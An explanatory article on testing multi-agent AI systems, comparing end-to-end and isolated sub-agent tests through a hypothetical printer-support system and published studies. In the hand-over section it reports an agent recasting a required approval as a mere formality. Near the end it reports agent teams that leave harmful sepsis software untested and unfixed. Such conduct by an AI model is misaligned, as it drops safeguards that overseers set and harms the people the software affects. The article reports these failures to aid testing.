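# Testing how an orchestrator agent routes work: full-pipeline tests and tests of sub-agents in isolation

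## Orchestrators, sub-agents and the two ways to test them

An orchestrator is an AI agent that receives a request and decides which of several specialised agents, called sub-agents, should work on it. Companies use orchestrators for customer service, where one sub-agent might handle refunds and another technical faults. In some coding assistants, the orchestrator is the main agent, which edits files itself and sends sub-agents to search a large codebase. Different developers call the orchestrator a supervisor, lead agent, manager or dispatcher.

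When work is divided, each agent needs only short instructions and a few tools. Shu, Das and colleagues measured the gain from this at Amazon's cloud business in *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024). They wrote 30 scenarios in each of three domains (travel planning, mortgages and software development) and ran them twice, once with an orchestrator and sub-agents and once with a single agent that held all the tools. Every agent used the same model. The orchestrator and its sub-agents met every requirement in 90% of the scenarios in each domain. The single agent did so in 60% of the travel scenarios, 80% of the mortgage scenarios and 53% of the software scenarios, and it more often picked the wrong tool or made up arguments for it. A current model would probably handle a long list of tools better than the 2024 model used in the study.

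Dividing the work also introduces a new kind of mistake, because the orchestrator can send a request to the wrong agent, or to the right agent without some of the facts it needs. The customer sees a bad answer either way, so developers can seldom tell from the answer alone which part to repair.

### Agents and tool calls

A large language model (LLM) produces text, and it needs a program around it to look up a payment or send an email. The developer describes each tool to the model by giving its name, what it does and the arguments it takes. The model can then output a tool call, which is a structured block containing the name of a tool and values for its arguments. The surrounding program reads the block, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an output without a tool call, normally the answer. Anthropic's *How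 tool use works* stresses that the model runs nothing itself. The model also receives only a tool's description and results, not its code, so a vague description can be enough to cause a wrong call.

An LLM that uses tools in such a loop is an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and calls those in which a programmer has fixed the path in code "workflows". Both can route requests. In a routing workflow, a model or an ordinary classifier sorts each request into one of a few categories, such as general questions, refunds and technical support, and code sends it on. An orchestrator can also answer a request itself, call two sub-agents at once, or read one sub-agent's reply and then decide to consult another, so there is more to test than whether it picked the right category.

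### One request, from the customer to the answer

A hypothetical company that sells printers online has a customer-service system with an orchestrator and three sub-agents. The billing sub-agent can look up payments and issue refunds. The orders sub-agent can track a parcel, change a delivery address or cancel an order. The technical sub-agent can search the manuals and run a remote check on a printer. The orchestrator has none of these tools and can only write to a sub-agent or to the customer.

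A customer writes: "You charged me twice for order 5530. Please refund one of the payments." A run that goes well looks like this:

1. The program gives the request to the orchestrator's model, along with its instructions and a short description of each sub-agent.
2. The orchestrator addresses a message to the billing sub-agent: "Customer reports two charges for order 5530. Check, and refund the duplicate."
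3. The program starts the billing sub-agent with that message as its input.
4. The billing sub-agent calls its payment look-up with the order number. The result shows two payments of £129, a minute apart. It then calls the refund tool with the number of the later payment, and the tool returns a confirmation.
5. The billing sub-agent writes its final message: it found a duplicate and refunded £129, which should arrive within five days.
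6. The program passes this message to the orchestrator, which writes the answer to the customer.

The program records every message, routing decision, tool call and result in a run. This record is the trace, which some developers call a "transcript" or "trajectory".

### What the orchestrator decides

The orchestrator made a routing decision in step 2 when it chose to delegate and picked billing. It also wrote a hand-over message, and in step 6 it had to handle the reply. A system can get any of these wrong while getting the others right.

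An orchestrator can delegate too little or too much. Shu and colleagues describe runs in which the supervisor kept asking the user questions when it should have passed the work on. The opposite error is to call sub-agents for work the orchestrator could do itself. Anthropic warns in its agent software documentation that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. When Anthropic's coding assistant runs on Opus 5 with its standard instructions, it adds a line against calling sub-agents unasked. Changing an orchestrator's model may therefore change its routing even if the instructions stay the same, which is a good reason to rerun routing tests after every model change.

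The orchestrator chooses a sub-agent by matching the request against the sub-agents' descriptions. A misroute occurs when it sends work to a sub-agent that the testers didn't label suitable. Misroutes are more likely when descriptions overlap. For example, if a customer wants a refund for a printer that never arrived, the billing sub-agent can issue the refund and the orders sub-agent can find the parcel, but short descriptions of the two may not make clear which should go first.

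The hand-over message matters most when the sub-agent can't see the earlier conversation. In Anthropic's software, a sub-agent normally starts a fresh conversation with its own instructions, and the orchestrator's message is the only content that passes between them. (The exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far.) If the orchestrator leaves out the order number, the billing sub-agent won't have it. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes the opposite default, in which the receiving agent sees the entire conversation unless the developer filters it. The same omission would do little harm there, so a tester has to know which design is in use before deciding how strictly to judge the message.

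An orchestrator can include the right material in a message and still introduce errors into it. In the software scenarios of Shu and colleagues, the supervisor often had to pass one sub-agent's code to another. The system succeeded in 73% of scenarios when the supervisor retyped the code into its message, and in 90% when it could insert a short reference that the program then replaced with the original text. The difference is about five of the 30 scenarios, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but retyping long code would understandably introduce errors.

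The orchestrator also has to handle the reply. It receives only the sub-agent's final message, which it may shorten for the customer. It can lose the "within five days", or fail to notice that the reply calls for a second sub-agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details often disappear after several hand-overs through an orchestrator. Systems that use the "handoff" pattern in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* avoid this step by passing control of the conversation to the specialist, which answers the customer directly and is responsible for the wording.

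### Delegation as a tool call

In many systems the orchestrator delegates by means of an ordinary tool call. Shu and colleagues gave their supervisor a tool named `send_message` with two fields, `recipient` and `content`. If the printer company did the same, its trace would contain these two lines, the first from the orchestrator and the second from the billing sub-agent:

```
send_message(recipient="billing", content="Customer reports two charges for order 5530. ...")
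issue_refund(payment="P-882", amount=129)
```

The first line is a routing decision with its hand-over message, and the second moves money. Both are written as a tool name and some arguments.

Other frameworks differ in the details. Anthropic's software has a tool called `Agent`, which takes the type of sub-agent and a prompt. OpenAI's creates a separate tool for each destination and includes the recipient in the tool's name, as in `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The UK AI Security Institute's testing framework follows the same convention, and the institute's *Multi Agent* gives `transfer_to_web_surfer` as an example.

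Because the orchestrator delegates through a tool call, testers can find its routing decisions in a trace with a simple search instead of interpreting its prose. But a general score for "correct tool calls" will combine misroutes with mistakes inside the sub-agents unless the tester separates the two by tool name. Anthropic's delegation tool used to appear in traces as `Task`, and the documentation advises checking for both the old and new names. A script that looked only for the new one would find no delegation in an older trace. Anthropic's software also marks each message from inside a sub-agent with the identifier of the call that started that sub-agent, so a tester can assign every later tool call to the agent that made it.

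A search for delegation calls misses two kinds of routing decision. When the orchestrator decides not to delegate, it makes no call, so the tester has to notice the absence. Other decisions are missed because some systems route requests without delegation calls. Shu and colleagues also built a mode in which a fast classifier sends simple requests straight to a sub-agent, while the supervisor handles requests that need more than forwarding and those whose classification is uncertain. In a tutorial from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, the routing model fills in a single field with "refund" or "question_answering", and ordinary code then routes the request. Testers of such systems must make sure that the trace records the classifier's output or the field, since no tool call will show it.

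### Isolated tests, end-to-end tests and the course between them

An isolated test runs one sub-agent without the orchestrator, on an input that the tester wrote. For the billing sub-agent, the tester might write "Order 5530 has two payments of £129. Refund the later one" and check that the refund tool receives the right payment number. The test shows only whether the sub-agent does its job when given a clear request of the right kind. Microsoft's *Evaluation* (2025), part of its guidance on systems with several agents, lists whether a specialised agent completes its tasks, whether it calls the right tools, how good its responses are and how it behaves at the limits of its ability. It lists routing, the division of tasks and the assembly of the final answer separately, under the orchestrator, and an isolated test of the billing sub-agent covers none of these.

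In an end-to-end test, the tester sends the customer's own words to the orchestrator, lets the whole system run and judges whether the customer got what they asked for, which is what the company cares about most. The tester should check more than the text of the reply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. However, LangChain's *Application-specific evaluation approaches* points out that a test that judges only the result treats the agent as a black box, usually takes a while to run and leaves the developer guessing about the cause of a failure.

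A middle course between the two is to run the whole system, as in an end-to-end test, and also score single steps from the trace. This shows which steps went right on the inputs that arose in the run, including hand-over messages that no tester would have thought to write. The LangChain tutorial does this for the support bot of an online music shop. For a question about how many songs by James Brown the shop has, the test data contain the correct answer, 20, and an expected path, which consists of a routing decision (the question-answering sub-agent) followed by a choice of tool (the track look-up tool).

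Shu and colleagues test with written assertions, which are statements that must hold for a run to succeed. User-side assertions cover what the user can observe, such as that the user is told a flight is booked. System-side assertions cover what the user cannot see, such as that the flight agent searched before it booked. These need care, because a system can reach a good result by a path the tester did not foresee. Anthropic found that tests requiring an exact sequence of tool calls are too brittle, and it often prefers to grade what the agent produced. A routing test still has to check the path, because the path is what it measures, but it can accept more than one suitable sub-agent.

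A tester can also run the orchestrator's routing step alone. The LangChain tutorial feeds conversations directly to the routing model and compares its choice with a label. In one test message, a customer who recently bought a cover of a song has forgotten who recorded it and asks which versions the shop has. The correct label is question answering, though the mention of a purchase might suggest a refund. These tests are quick because each takes one model call, and they best suit the first decision in a conversation. For later decisions, as LangChain notes, the tester has to supply all the earlier steps, and realistic ones are hard to write.

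### The 200 test requests

The printer company's team tests its system end to end by running each of 200 customer requests through it once. The team keeps the trace of every run so that it can also score individual steps. The tools work on a test copy of the company's records, so a refund changes an entry there and no money moves. The team resets the copy before each run.

For each request, the team prepares a label and a description of the correct result in advance. The label names the sub-agent that should receive the work, or several if more than one would be suitable. The description covers what the records should contain at the end and what the customer should learn from the answer. The team judges success by the result alone and uses the labels only to score routing. For the double charge on order 5530, the label is billing, and the run succeeds if the records show exactly one of the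 two payments as refunded and the answer tells the customer so.

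## Why some teams test only through the full pipeline

In the printer company's end-to-end test, 157 of the 200 runs succeeded. A team could judge quality by that score alone, without testing the sub-agents or the orchestrator's choices separately. It would have practical reasons for this, several of them good. But teams that publish their methods rarely do so. They tend to use end-to-end tests as the main suite and add some tests of smaller parts, often because full runs are slow and their failures are hard to trace.

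### Inputs that exist only during a run

To test the billing sub-agent in isolation, a tester has to guess what message the orchestrator would send it, and that message varies from run to run. The guess will probably be more complete than the real message, because a tester who knows what the sub-agent needs will tend to include it.

Anthropic met this problem in its research system, where a lead agent divides a question among sub-agents that search the web in parallel. According to the company's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), the lead agent at first wrote instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. All three might have passed isolated tests with well-written tasks. The team fixed the problem by changing the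 lead agent to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The team also found that small changes to the lead agent could alter the sub-agents' behaviour unpredictably, so hand-written test inputs may no longer be realistic after the lead agent is next edited.

An orchestrator is also hard to test in isolation, because without sub-agents it has nothing to coordinate. *Aether* (2026), which describes a system for validating computer networks, gives test scores for the specialised agents but not for the assistant that coordinates them, on the grounds that the assistant mainly deals with the user and the other agents. Testers can replace the sub-agents with a simulator, as *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) does, but the results then depend on the simulator's assumptions.

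### Different routes to the same result

There are at least two good ways to route the refund for a printer that never arrived. The orchestrator might have the orders agent confirm that the parcel is lost, then request the refund from the billing agent. Or it might have the orders agent trace the parcel while the billing agent finds the payment, and request the refund once both have replied. A test that expects the first sequence will fail a run that follows the second.

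Anthropic's research agents vary even more. One run may consult three sources and another ten, and both can find the right answer. The team therefore judged whether the agents reached the right outcome by a reasonable process. For agents that change records over many turns, it had more success checking the final state than every turn. For complex jobs, it recommends checking at a few points whether the specific changes expected by then have happened. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, similarly checks whether its customer-service agents solved the customer's problem and how the system performed at key checkpoints along the way.

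A test that checks only the outcome can be too lenient. If the orchestrator sends a refund request to the orders sub-agent, which returns it, and then tries billing, the run counts as a success even though it took longer and cost more. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies a stricter rule to its DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in customers' software. According to AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product*, a run passes only if the agent finds the root cause through correct reasoning and with the right evidence. An LLM compares the agent's report with a reference answer, because the wording differs from run to run.

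### What the customer sees

Customers use the whole system, and its final answer can be bad even when each sub-agent does its job well. A Microsoft training module gives a made-up example in which a shopper wants to return one item from an order of three and get faster shipping for another. The returns agent checks the policy, the inventory agent confirms the stock and the shipping agent quotes a price. Each agent does well on its own measures, but the final reply contradicts itself because the promised refund doesn't account for the extra shipping cost.

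Real requests are often vaguer than this one. *Build, Judge, Optimize* (2026) describes a grocery assistant whose users ask for "my usuals", set a budget and then change their minds. Its developers first built a single agent, but early misunderstandings carried over unnoticed into later actions. They replaced it with an orchestrator and sub-agents, which gave them more control but made the components depend more tightly on one another. They score each conversation as a whole because the quality of a shopping basket depends on everything that happened before it.

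### The work of keeping labels current

Routing tests need labels from people with some expertise. For *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026), a study of an office assistant with 110 agents, three trained linguists each annotated 1,435 real requests, choosing from a shortlist of five candidates for each. That is 4,305 sets of judgements before any testing. The labels were at least fairly consistent, as the annotators shared at least one valid choice for 94% of the requests.

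Longer jobs need more elaborate labels. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels 166 workplace tasks with complete delegation plans, which specify when to delegate, which kinds of sub-agent to use and what sub-tasks to give them. The plan for one task, a presentation surveying research papers, uses nine sub-agents in three rounds.

Such plans go out of date when the sub-agents change. For example, a plan that assigns work to a general "coder" no longer fits once developers replace the coder with separate sub-agents for office documents and for outside services. To compare systems with different sets of sub-agents, Ding and colleagues first had to describe every sub-agent, planned or actual, in terms of 24 common functions.

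Changing the model can also make a label wrong, because one model may need to delegate a task that another should do itself. The annotators marked 89 of the tasks as needing delegation and 77 as not needing it, regardless of which model ran them. Yet across all the tasks, the option to delegate improved the performance of most of the open-source models and worsened that of the closed ones.

A description of the right result stays correct longer. The customer with order 5530 should get one payment back whether the company has three sub-agents or thirty. The description changes when the company changes its refund policy, which somebody would have to write down anyway.

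### Slow runs and noisy scores

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) arranges agent tests in a pyramid. The lower layers, starting with tests of single tools, contain more tests and run faster, while the upper layers give more confidence. A team that tests only end to end does without the faster tests in the lower layers.

An AWS test scenario may take 20 minutes to set up, because it needs a working application with a fault in it, and the agent's investigation may take another 10 to 20. At that rate, 200 scenarios run one after another would take between four and six days. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computing. AWS warns that developers who face such delays settle for one passing scenario, release their change and find out about any damage when the full report arrives. They also bundle several changes into one test, and then can't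 tell which one made the difference.

Each run is also expensive. In *Anthropic*, a blog post on the research system, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's estimate that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as chats. Testing also takes more labor when people have to judge the answers. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), 20 people spent 500 hours rating and ranking simulated conversations with three versions of a health assistant. Meituan can automate more of the work, but it needs a realistic sandbox with databases, business rules and simulated users, which it considers a key challenge to build.

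Although full-pipeline tests are expensive, running each request only once gives a noisy score. One AWS scenario passed in only one of three attempts. The printer company's 157 successes in 200 requests give a success rate of 78.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points either way if the requests are a random sample of what customers ask.

Comparing two versions on the same requests removes only some of this uncertainty. Suppose the team rewrites the orchestrator's instructions, runs the 200 requests again and gets 163 successes. If 16 requests went from failure to success and 10 went the other way, the gain of six is weak evidence of an improvement, because 26 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Large improvements are easier to detect. Anthropic's team started with about 20 queries, which was often sufficient early on, when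 one change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%.

### Failures without a location

The printer company's score doesn't show what went wrong in the 43 failed runs. Microsoft warns in its guidance on multi-agent systems that an early error can spread from one agent to the next and obscure where it began. Somebody then has to read the trace. AWS publishes a sample trace that covers 25 minutes and contains 454 recorded operations.

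Full-pipeline testing also finds faults late. An end-to-end test can't run until the orchestrator and all the sub-agents work well enough to complete a run, so the developer of the technical sub-agent may learn of a mistake long after making it. Testing the sub-agent in isolation can find the mistake sooner and suggest a fix. *Aether* tested its agents individually and found that its network-testing agent failed mainly by giving its tool the wrong parameters. The paper concluded that a simpler tool might help.

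Microsoft's guidance therefore lists separate checks for each kind of component. For the orchestrator, these cover how it routes requests and how it recovers when a specialised agent fails. Other checks cover the registry, the directory of agents and what each can do. If the printer company's registry wrongly described the billing sub-agent as handling only invoices, a tester could spot the error without running any requests.

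Scoring in stages is another way to narrow down the cause of a failure. Engineers at Microsoft (2025) first check whether each query reached the right agent. They score the agent's document search only for the queries that did, so misrouted queries don't lower that score. They then compare the answers with references from subject-matter experts.

### How teams combine the two

*AgentMaster* (2025) tests almost only through the orchestrator. The paper describes submitting complex questions to a coordinator, which split them up and assigned the parts to agents for databases, documents, images and general queries. The team did not repeat isolated tests of the three specialised agents because it had found them reliable in earlier research. This saves work, but the earlier results hold only as long as the agents, their models and the messages they receive stay much the same.

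AWS relies mainly on end-to-end scenarios but has ways to avoid running each one in full. It keeps test applications running so developers can skip the set-up. Developers can also start a sub-agent directly with a prompt from an earlier full run, or restart any agent from a chosen point in a failed run. A recorded prompt is better than a guessed one because an orchestrator wrote it. But the team would need new recordings after changing the orchestrator's instructions or model, because the old ones reflect the earlier version.

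Anthropic also tested some parts of its research system separately. It built an agent that tested a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote the tool's description, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40% less time. Meituan tests the language models without any tools or business systems before it tests complete agents. These choices fit the advice in the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), which treats end-to-end success as the primary measure but says a single headline figure is not enough.

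### When end-to-end tests are enough

End-to-end tests can be enough for a system with few sub-agents, short runs and results that a program can check. The printer company's system is close to this. It has three sub-agents, so there are few places to look when a run fails, and a script can read the test records to see whether a refund went through. End-to-end tests are less suitable for a research assistant that writes long reports, because each report is hard to judge and someone may have to read a long trace to explain a bad one.

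Sub-agents with destructive tools need tests of their own. The billing sub-agent can issue refunds, and in a full run it receives only the messages that the current orchestrator writes. If those messages are always sensible, no end-to-end test will show what the sub-agent does when told to refund another customer's payment. A tester can send that instruction directly in an isolated test. For operations that change data or trigger outside actions, Microsoft recommends checking that every change is correct, that the agent had permission to make it, that a log records it and that the company can undo it.

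The same goes for a sub-agent that several products share. If the printer company's shops used the billing sub-agent through a second orchestrator, the billing team would learn little about the shops' messages from the 200 website requests. The team would also need a way to check a change to the sub-agent without running every product that uses it.

Rare but serious requests are the hardest to cover by sampling. Suppose one request in 200 is a report of a burning smell from a printer. A random sample of 200 requests then has a 37% chance of containing no such report, and one or two reports are too few to judge how reliably the system handles them. The team has to write such requests itself and run them many times, which takes much less compute if it can test the technical sub-agent and the orchestrator's first routing decision separately.

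## What tests of isolated sub-agents miss

The printer company's sub-agents pass 95% of their isolated tests, but the whole system succeeds on only 78.5% of the 200 requests. Misroutes account for part of the difference, and a slightly larger part comes from requests that reached the right sub-agent but still failed. These requests fail because a sub-agent in a full run depends on the messages it receives and on what the other agents do.

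### From 95% to 78.5%

The system's success rate depends on how often the orchestrator chooses a suitable sub-agent, and on how often a run succeeds after a good or a bad choice:

success = r × s(right) + (1 − r) × s(wrong)

Here r is the share of requests that the orchestrator routes correctly, s(right) is the success rate of those requests, and s(wrong) is the success rate of the misrouted ones. The formula is exact if all three numbers come from the same runs. The printer company's runs divide like this:

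| | Requests | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly routed | 180 | 153 | 27 | 85% |
| Misrouted | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 157 | 43 | 78.5% |

So r is 0.90, and the formula gives 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.785.

A team that hasn't run the full pipeline might multiply the routing score by the isolated pass rate and predict 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 171 successes. This is 14 above the true figure because of two errors that partly cancel. First, the calculation counts every misrouted request as a failure, although 4 of them succeeded, which makes the prediction 4 too low. (A sub-agent may return a request that it can't handle, for instance, and the orchestrator then tries another sub-agent.) Second, it assumes that sub-agents do as well on live requests as in isolated tests, but only 153 of the correctly routed requests succeeded, which makes the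 prediction 18 too high.

Based on the isolated tests, the team would have expected 9 failures among the correctly routed requests, but there were 27. Misrouted requests succeeded 20% of the time, but some of the 16 that failed might have failed with the right sub-agent too, because vague requests are harder both to route and to fulfil.

### Several agents in one task

If a request needs several sub-agents, s(right) can fall even when nothing goes wrong beyond the sub-agents' own errors. If three sub-agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, independently of one another, all three parts are correct only 86% of the time. Testers have to allow for this before they blame hand-overs for a low score.

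*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured success for single agents, subtasks and whole tasks. Its benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only the tools for its own role and has to ask other agents for anything else. There is no central orchestrator, but a designated agent reads the instruction and makes the first routing decisions by choosing which agents to involve. Most of the 300 tasks are workflows that change the company's records, such as escalating a customer's case and arranging a meeting about it. The others require a decision under company policy.

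Three AI models vote on whether each agent did its part, comparing its actions and the changes in the databases with a reference solution. Their verdicts matched human verdicts in 97 of 100 checked cases. A subtask passes only if every agent in it passes, and a task passes only if all its subtasks do.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall result. In single-stage tasks, its agents did their parts correctly 88% of the time, but only 61% of the workflows passed. In multi-stage workflows, it passed 78% of the subtasks and 50% of the whole tasks. Yu and colleagues infer that routing, context passing and coordination are the main bottleneck, rather than tool use within a role. The pass rates alone are weak evidence for this. If four agents each passed 88% of the time independently, all four would pass only 60% of the time. The agents' pass rates also come from full runs, so they already include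 failures caused by poor messages from other agents.

Comparing the results of one agent, which maintains the company's help articles, is more informative. It passed 163 of 253 times (64%) when it started the task and read the instruction itself, and 391 of 855 times (46%) when another agent started. Starting the task resembles an isolated test because the agent works from a complete instruction. The tasks also differed, so the hand-overs may not explain the whole drop, but the traces contain many cases where a colleague's message was missing or incomplete.

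### Requests that never reach the right sub-agent

A customer writes, "The printer came with a cracked screen and I want my money back." The orchestrator sends the request to the technical sub-agent because it mentions a cracked screen, and that sub-agent runs a remote check and reports that the printer works. The billing sub-agent never received the request, though it could have issued the refund and may have passed every refund test the team wrote.

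In the simulated company, agents often failed to call a colleague even when the instruction told them to. Some tasks combined specialised work with emails and meetings, which belonged to a collaboration specialist. The starting agent would do its own part and then try to handle the emails and meetings itself, so the specialist's ability made no difference. Testing the specialist in isolation would miss this failure, because such a test starts once the specialist has already been called.

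### Hand-over messages that lose information

Suppose a customer says one of the two cartridges in order 6104 is missing and asks for a refund for that one only. The orchestrator writes to the billing sub-agent: "Customer wants a refund for order 6104." The sub-agent refunds the whole order, which is a reasonable response to that message. A tester who sent the sub-agent "Refund one cartridge from order 6104" would have seen it refund only that cartridge.

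Yu and colleagues found agents that asked another agent to write a help article but left the text out of the request. In one run, the second agent asked for the text, but the first ended its work without sending it. Timing caused other failures. One agent asked a software tester agent to change a file on a branch (a separate working copy of the code) before creating the branch. The tester's attempt failed, and no agent repeated the request once the branch existed.

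How often such omissions occur depends on the model. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. In the researchers' own set-up, an orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer and then wrote instructions for a coding sub-agent, which saw nothing else. The exact names of the input and output fields went missing in about 10% of the builds. Without those names, the sub-agent can write sound code that doesn't fit the customer's system. The problem was worse with weaker models and absent with the strongest ones. A team with a leading model may therefore see few omissions this obvious, though it should check before relying on that.

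An orchestrator can also send information to the wrong place. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 27 models on writing the instructions for several sub-agents at once. In one scenario with two similar hand-over instructions, the models gave each one to the wrong role about a quarter of the time. They also left out background that a role needed. The instructions could still look tidy, so a person skimming them might not notice what was missing.

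A hand-over message can mention a requirement and still weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives the example of a job that needs approval before it can continue. The message to the next agent mentions the approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. A check that only searches for the word "approval" would pass this message. Similarly, the printer company might require a customer to return a printer before getting a refund, but the orchestrator might pass this on as "the customer is returning the printer".

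Information also gets lost when a sub-agent reports back to the orchestrator. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator sends a sub-agent to the World Bank's website for economic growth figures, but the site's rules against automated visitors stop it from opening a page. Unless the sub-agent reports this, the orchestrator can't tell a blocked page from missing data. An isolated test would catch the omission only if the tester had blocked a page on purpose and then checked whether the sub-agent's final message gave the reason.

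### Errors that cancel out

Two faulty sub-agents can produce good results together. Suppose the technical sub-agent recommends replacement printers too readily, while the orders sub-agent requires too much evidence before sending one, so the company sends about the right number. A developer tests the orders sub-agent alone, finds it too strict and corrects it. Its isolated pass rate rises, but the company starts replacing printers that only needed a new cable.

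*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes "self-defeating improvements" in systems of machine-learning models that feed one another. Developers replace one model with a version that scores better on its own test, and a model that uses its output then gets worse. The term applies only if the dependent model is still worse after developers retrain it on the new output. The study was done before LLM agents were common. Nushi and colleagues had examined the same kind of entanglement between components in 2017 by simulating fixes to single components.

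In one of the paper's constructed examples, two classifiers make opposite mistakes, and a third model combines their answers and gets everything right. When a perfect version replaces one of the two classifiers, the third model starts to make errors because the pattern it relied on is gone.

Wu and colleagues also found the effect in a realistic system for self-driving cars. One model estimated distances from a pair of camera images, and a second used the estimates to detect cars. The researchers trained a new version of the distance model with a different objective, which reduced its error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the car detector, and its average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. A different type of car detector lost nearly as much. The first detector scored 68.06 with perfect distances, so accurate distances do help. The new distance model probably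 lowered the scores because it was better at close range but worse further away, where most of the cars were.

The drop in car detection was only about one point, but the same cause could affect a team of LLM agents. If most isolated tests of the technical sub-agent concern questions about the manual, while most live requests need a remote check, a new version could score higher on the tests but handle live requests worse. Matching the mix of test cases to that of live requests would reveal this without a full run. Errors that cancel between agents are harder to find because each agent's own score really does improve. LLM systems may also adjust less than the retrained car detectors did, because developers often change one sub-agent and leave the orchestrator's model and instructions unchanged.

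When Yu and colleagues compared two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model in multi-stage workflows, the larger model passed more subtasks but completed fewer whole tasks. It passed 68 of 120 subtasks and 6 of 40 whole tasks, compared with 63 subtasks and 9 whole tasks for the smaller model. In a representative failure, the larger model sent the right email and arranged the right meeting, then tried to update a help article itself instead of asking the colleague who had the tools to do it. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about model size.

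### Duties that each agent leaves to another

A customer's printer gets lost in the post. The orders sub-agent sends a replacement, and the billing sub-agent refunds the payment. Each did what the orchestrator asked, but the customer now has a free printer because nobody had told either sub-agent to check whether the other had already settled the complaint.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of gap by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine. In one experiment, the job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team's project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder. All nine agents used the same model. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average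 cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the data, so the agents had to decide how far to favour one over the other.

The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testers therefore can't assume from a small gap on one task that the same model will work safely in a team on another.

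Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group each leave a shared duty to the others. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover this were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agents' software scored 24 points higher than the teams'. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. By that calculation, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

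The calculation is statistical and can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The AI model that labelled the behaviours from the transcripts also had each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

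Having the coders review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions mentioned safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. This suggests that testers can test a duty in isolation only after someone has assigned it. Once the printer company instructs the billing sub-agent to check for a replacement before issuing a refund, a tester can add a replacement to the records and see whether the sub-agent withholds the refund.

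### Faults that a realistic isolated test can find

Isolated tests sometimes miss a fault because they are unrealistic. IBM has a system of agents that helps engineers monitor software, for example by turning a written request into a chart. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes two defects that the team found when it tested its agents one at a time.

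The charting agent's instructions prohibited code fences, the markers that separate code from ordinary text, but the parser that read its output accepted only fenced text. Both models the team tried followed the instructions, so the pipeline as shipped would have produced no charts. An earlier evaluation had checked whether each agent returned a response without a network error. The charting agent would pass that test even if its response contained no chart.

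The other defect affected an agent that decides how much monitoring data to keep. The agent used the Llama 3.3 model on IBM's hosting service. The software that converts each conversation into the form the model reads left out tool results whenever the conversation included a system message (the developer's standing instructions), so the model kept repeating the same tool call until it reached a limit. The same model did not have the problem on another host. The team fixed it by moving the instructions into the user's first message.

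Neither defect involved the orchestrator or a second agent. To find them, the team needed the real instructions, model, parser and hosting service, but could use simple substitutes for the outside services the data agent consulted. Ordinary software tests with made-up model output would have passed, because a developer naturally writes it in the form the parser expects. Siddharth and colleagues recommend a "contract test", which runs the parser on real model output. This test needs repeating whenever the model or host changes.

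Similar faults appear in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. With GPT-5.4, the agent that handled emails and meetings passed only 10 of 31 times in multi-stage workflows. In several traces the agent itself made the mistake, although it often came last in the chain and could have suffered from poor hand-overs. It gave the calendar tool an email address where the tool expected the calendar's name, and in one trace it carried on after the tool reported the error. A test of that agent with the real calendar tool would probably have found the mistake.

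IBM's team scored the orchestrator's routing separately but did not measure any end-to-end workflows. Its results show how much realistic isolated tests can find, but not how many other failures would appear once the agents worked together.

### Choosing between the two

Siddharth and colleagues compare the IBM defects with the categories in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that sorts failures into faults of specification, misalignment between agents and faults in verifying the result. The defects fall outside all three categories because they occur between one agent and the software that serves its model. Testers can often find a poor specification or a missing check by examining a single agent, but misalignment involves at least two.

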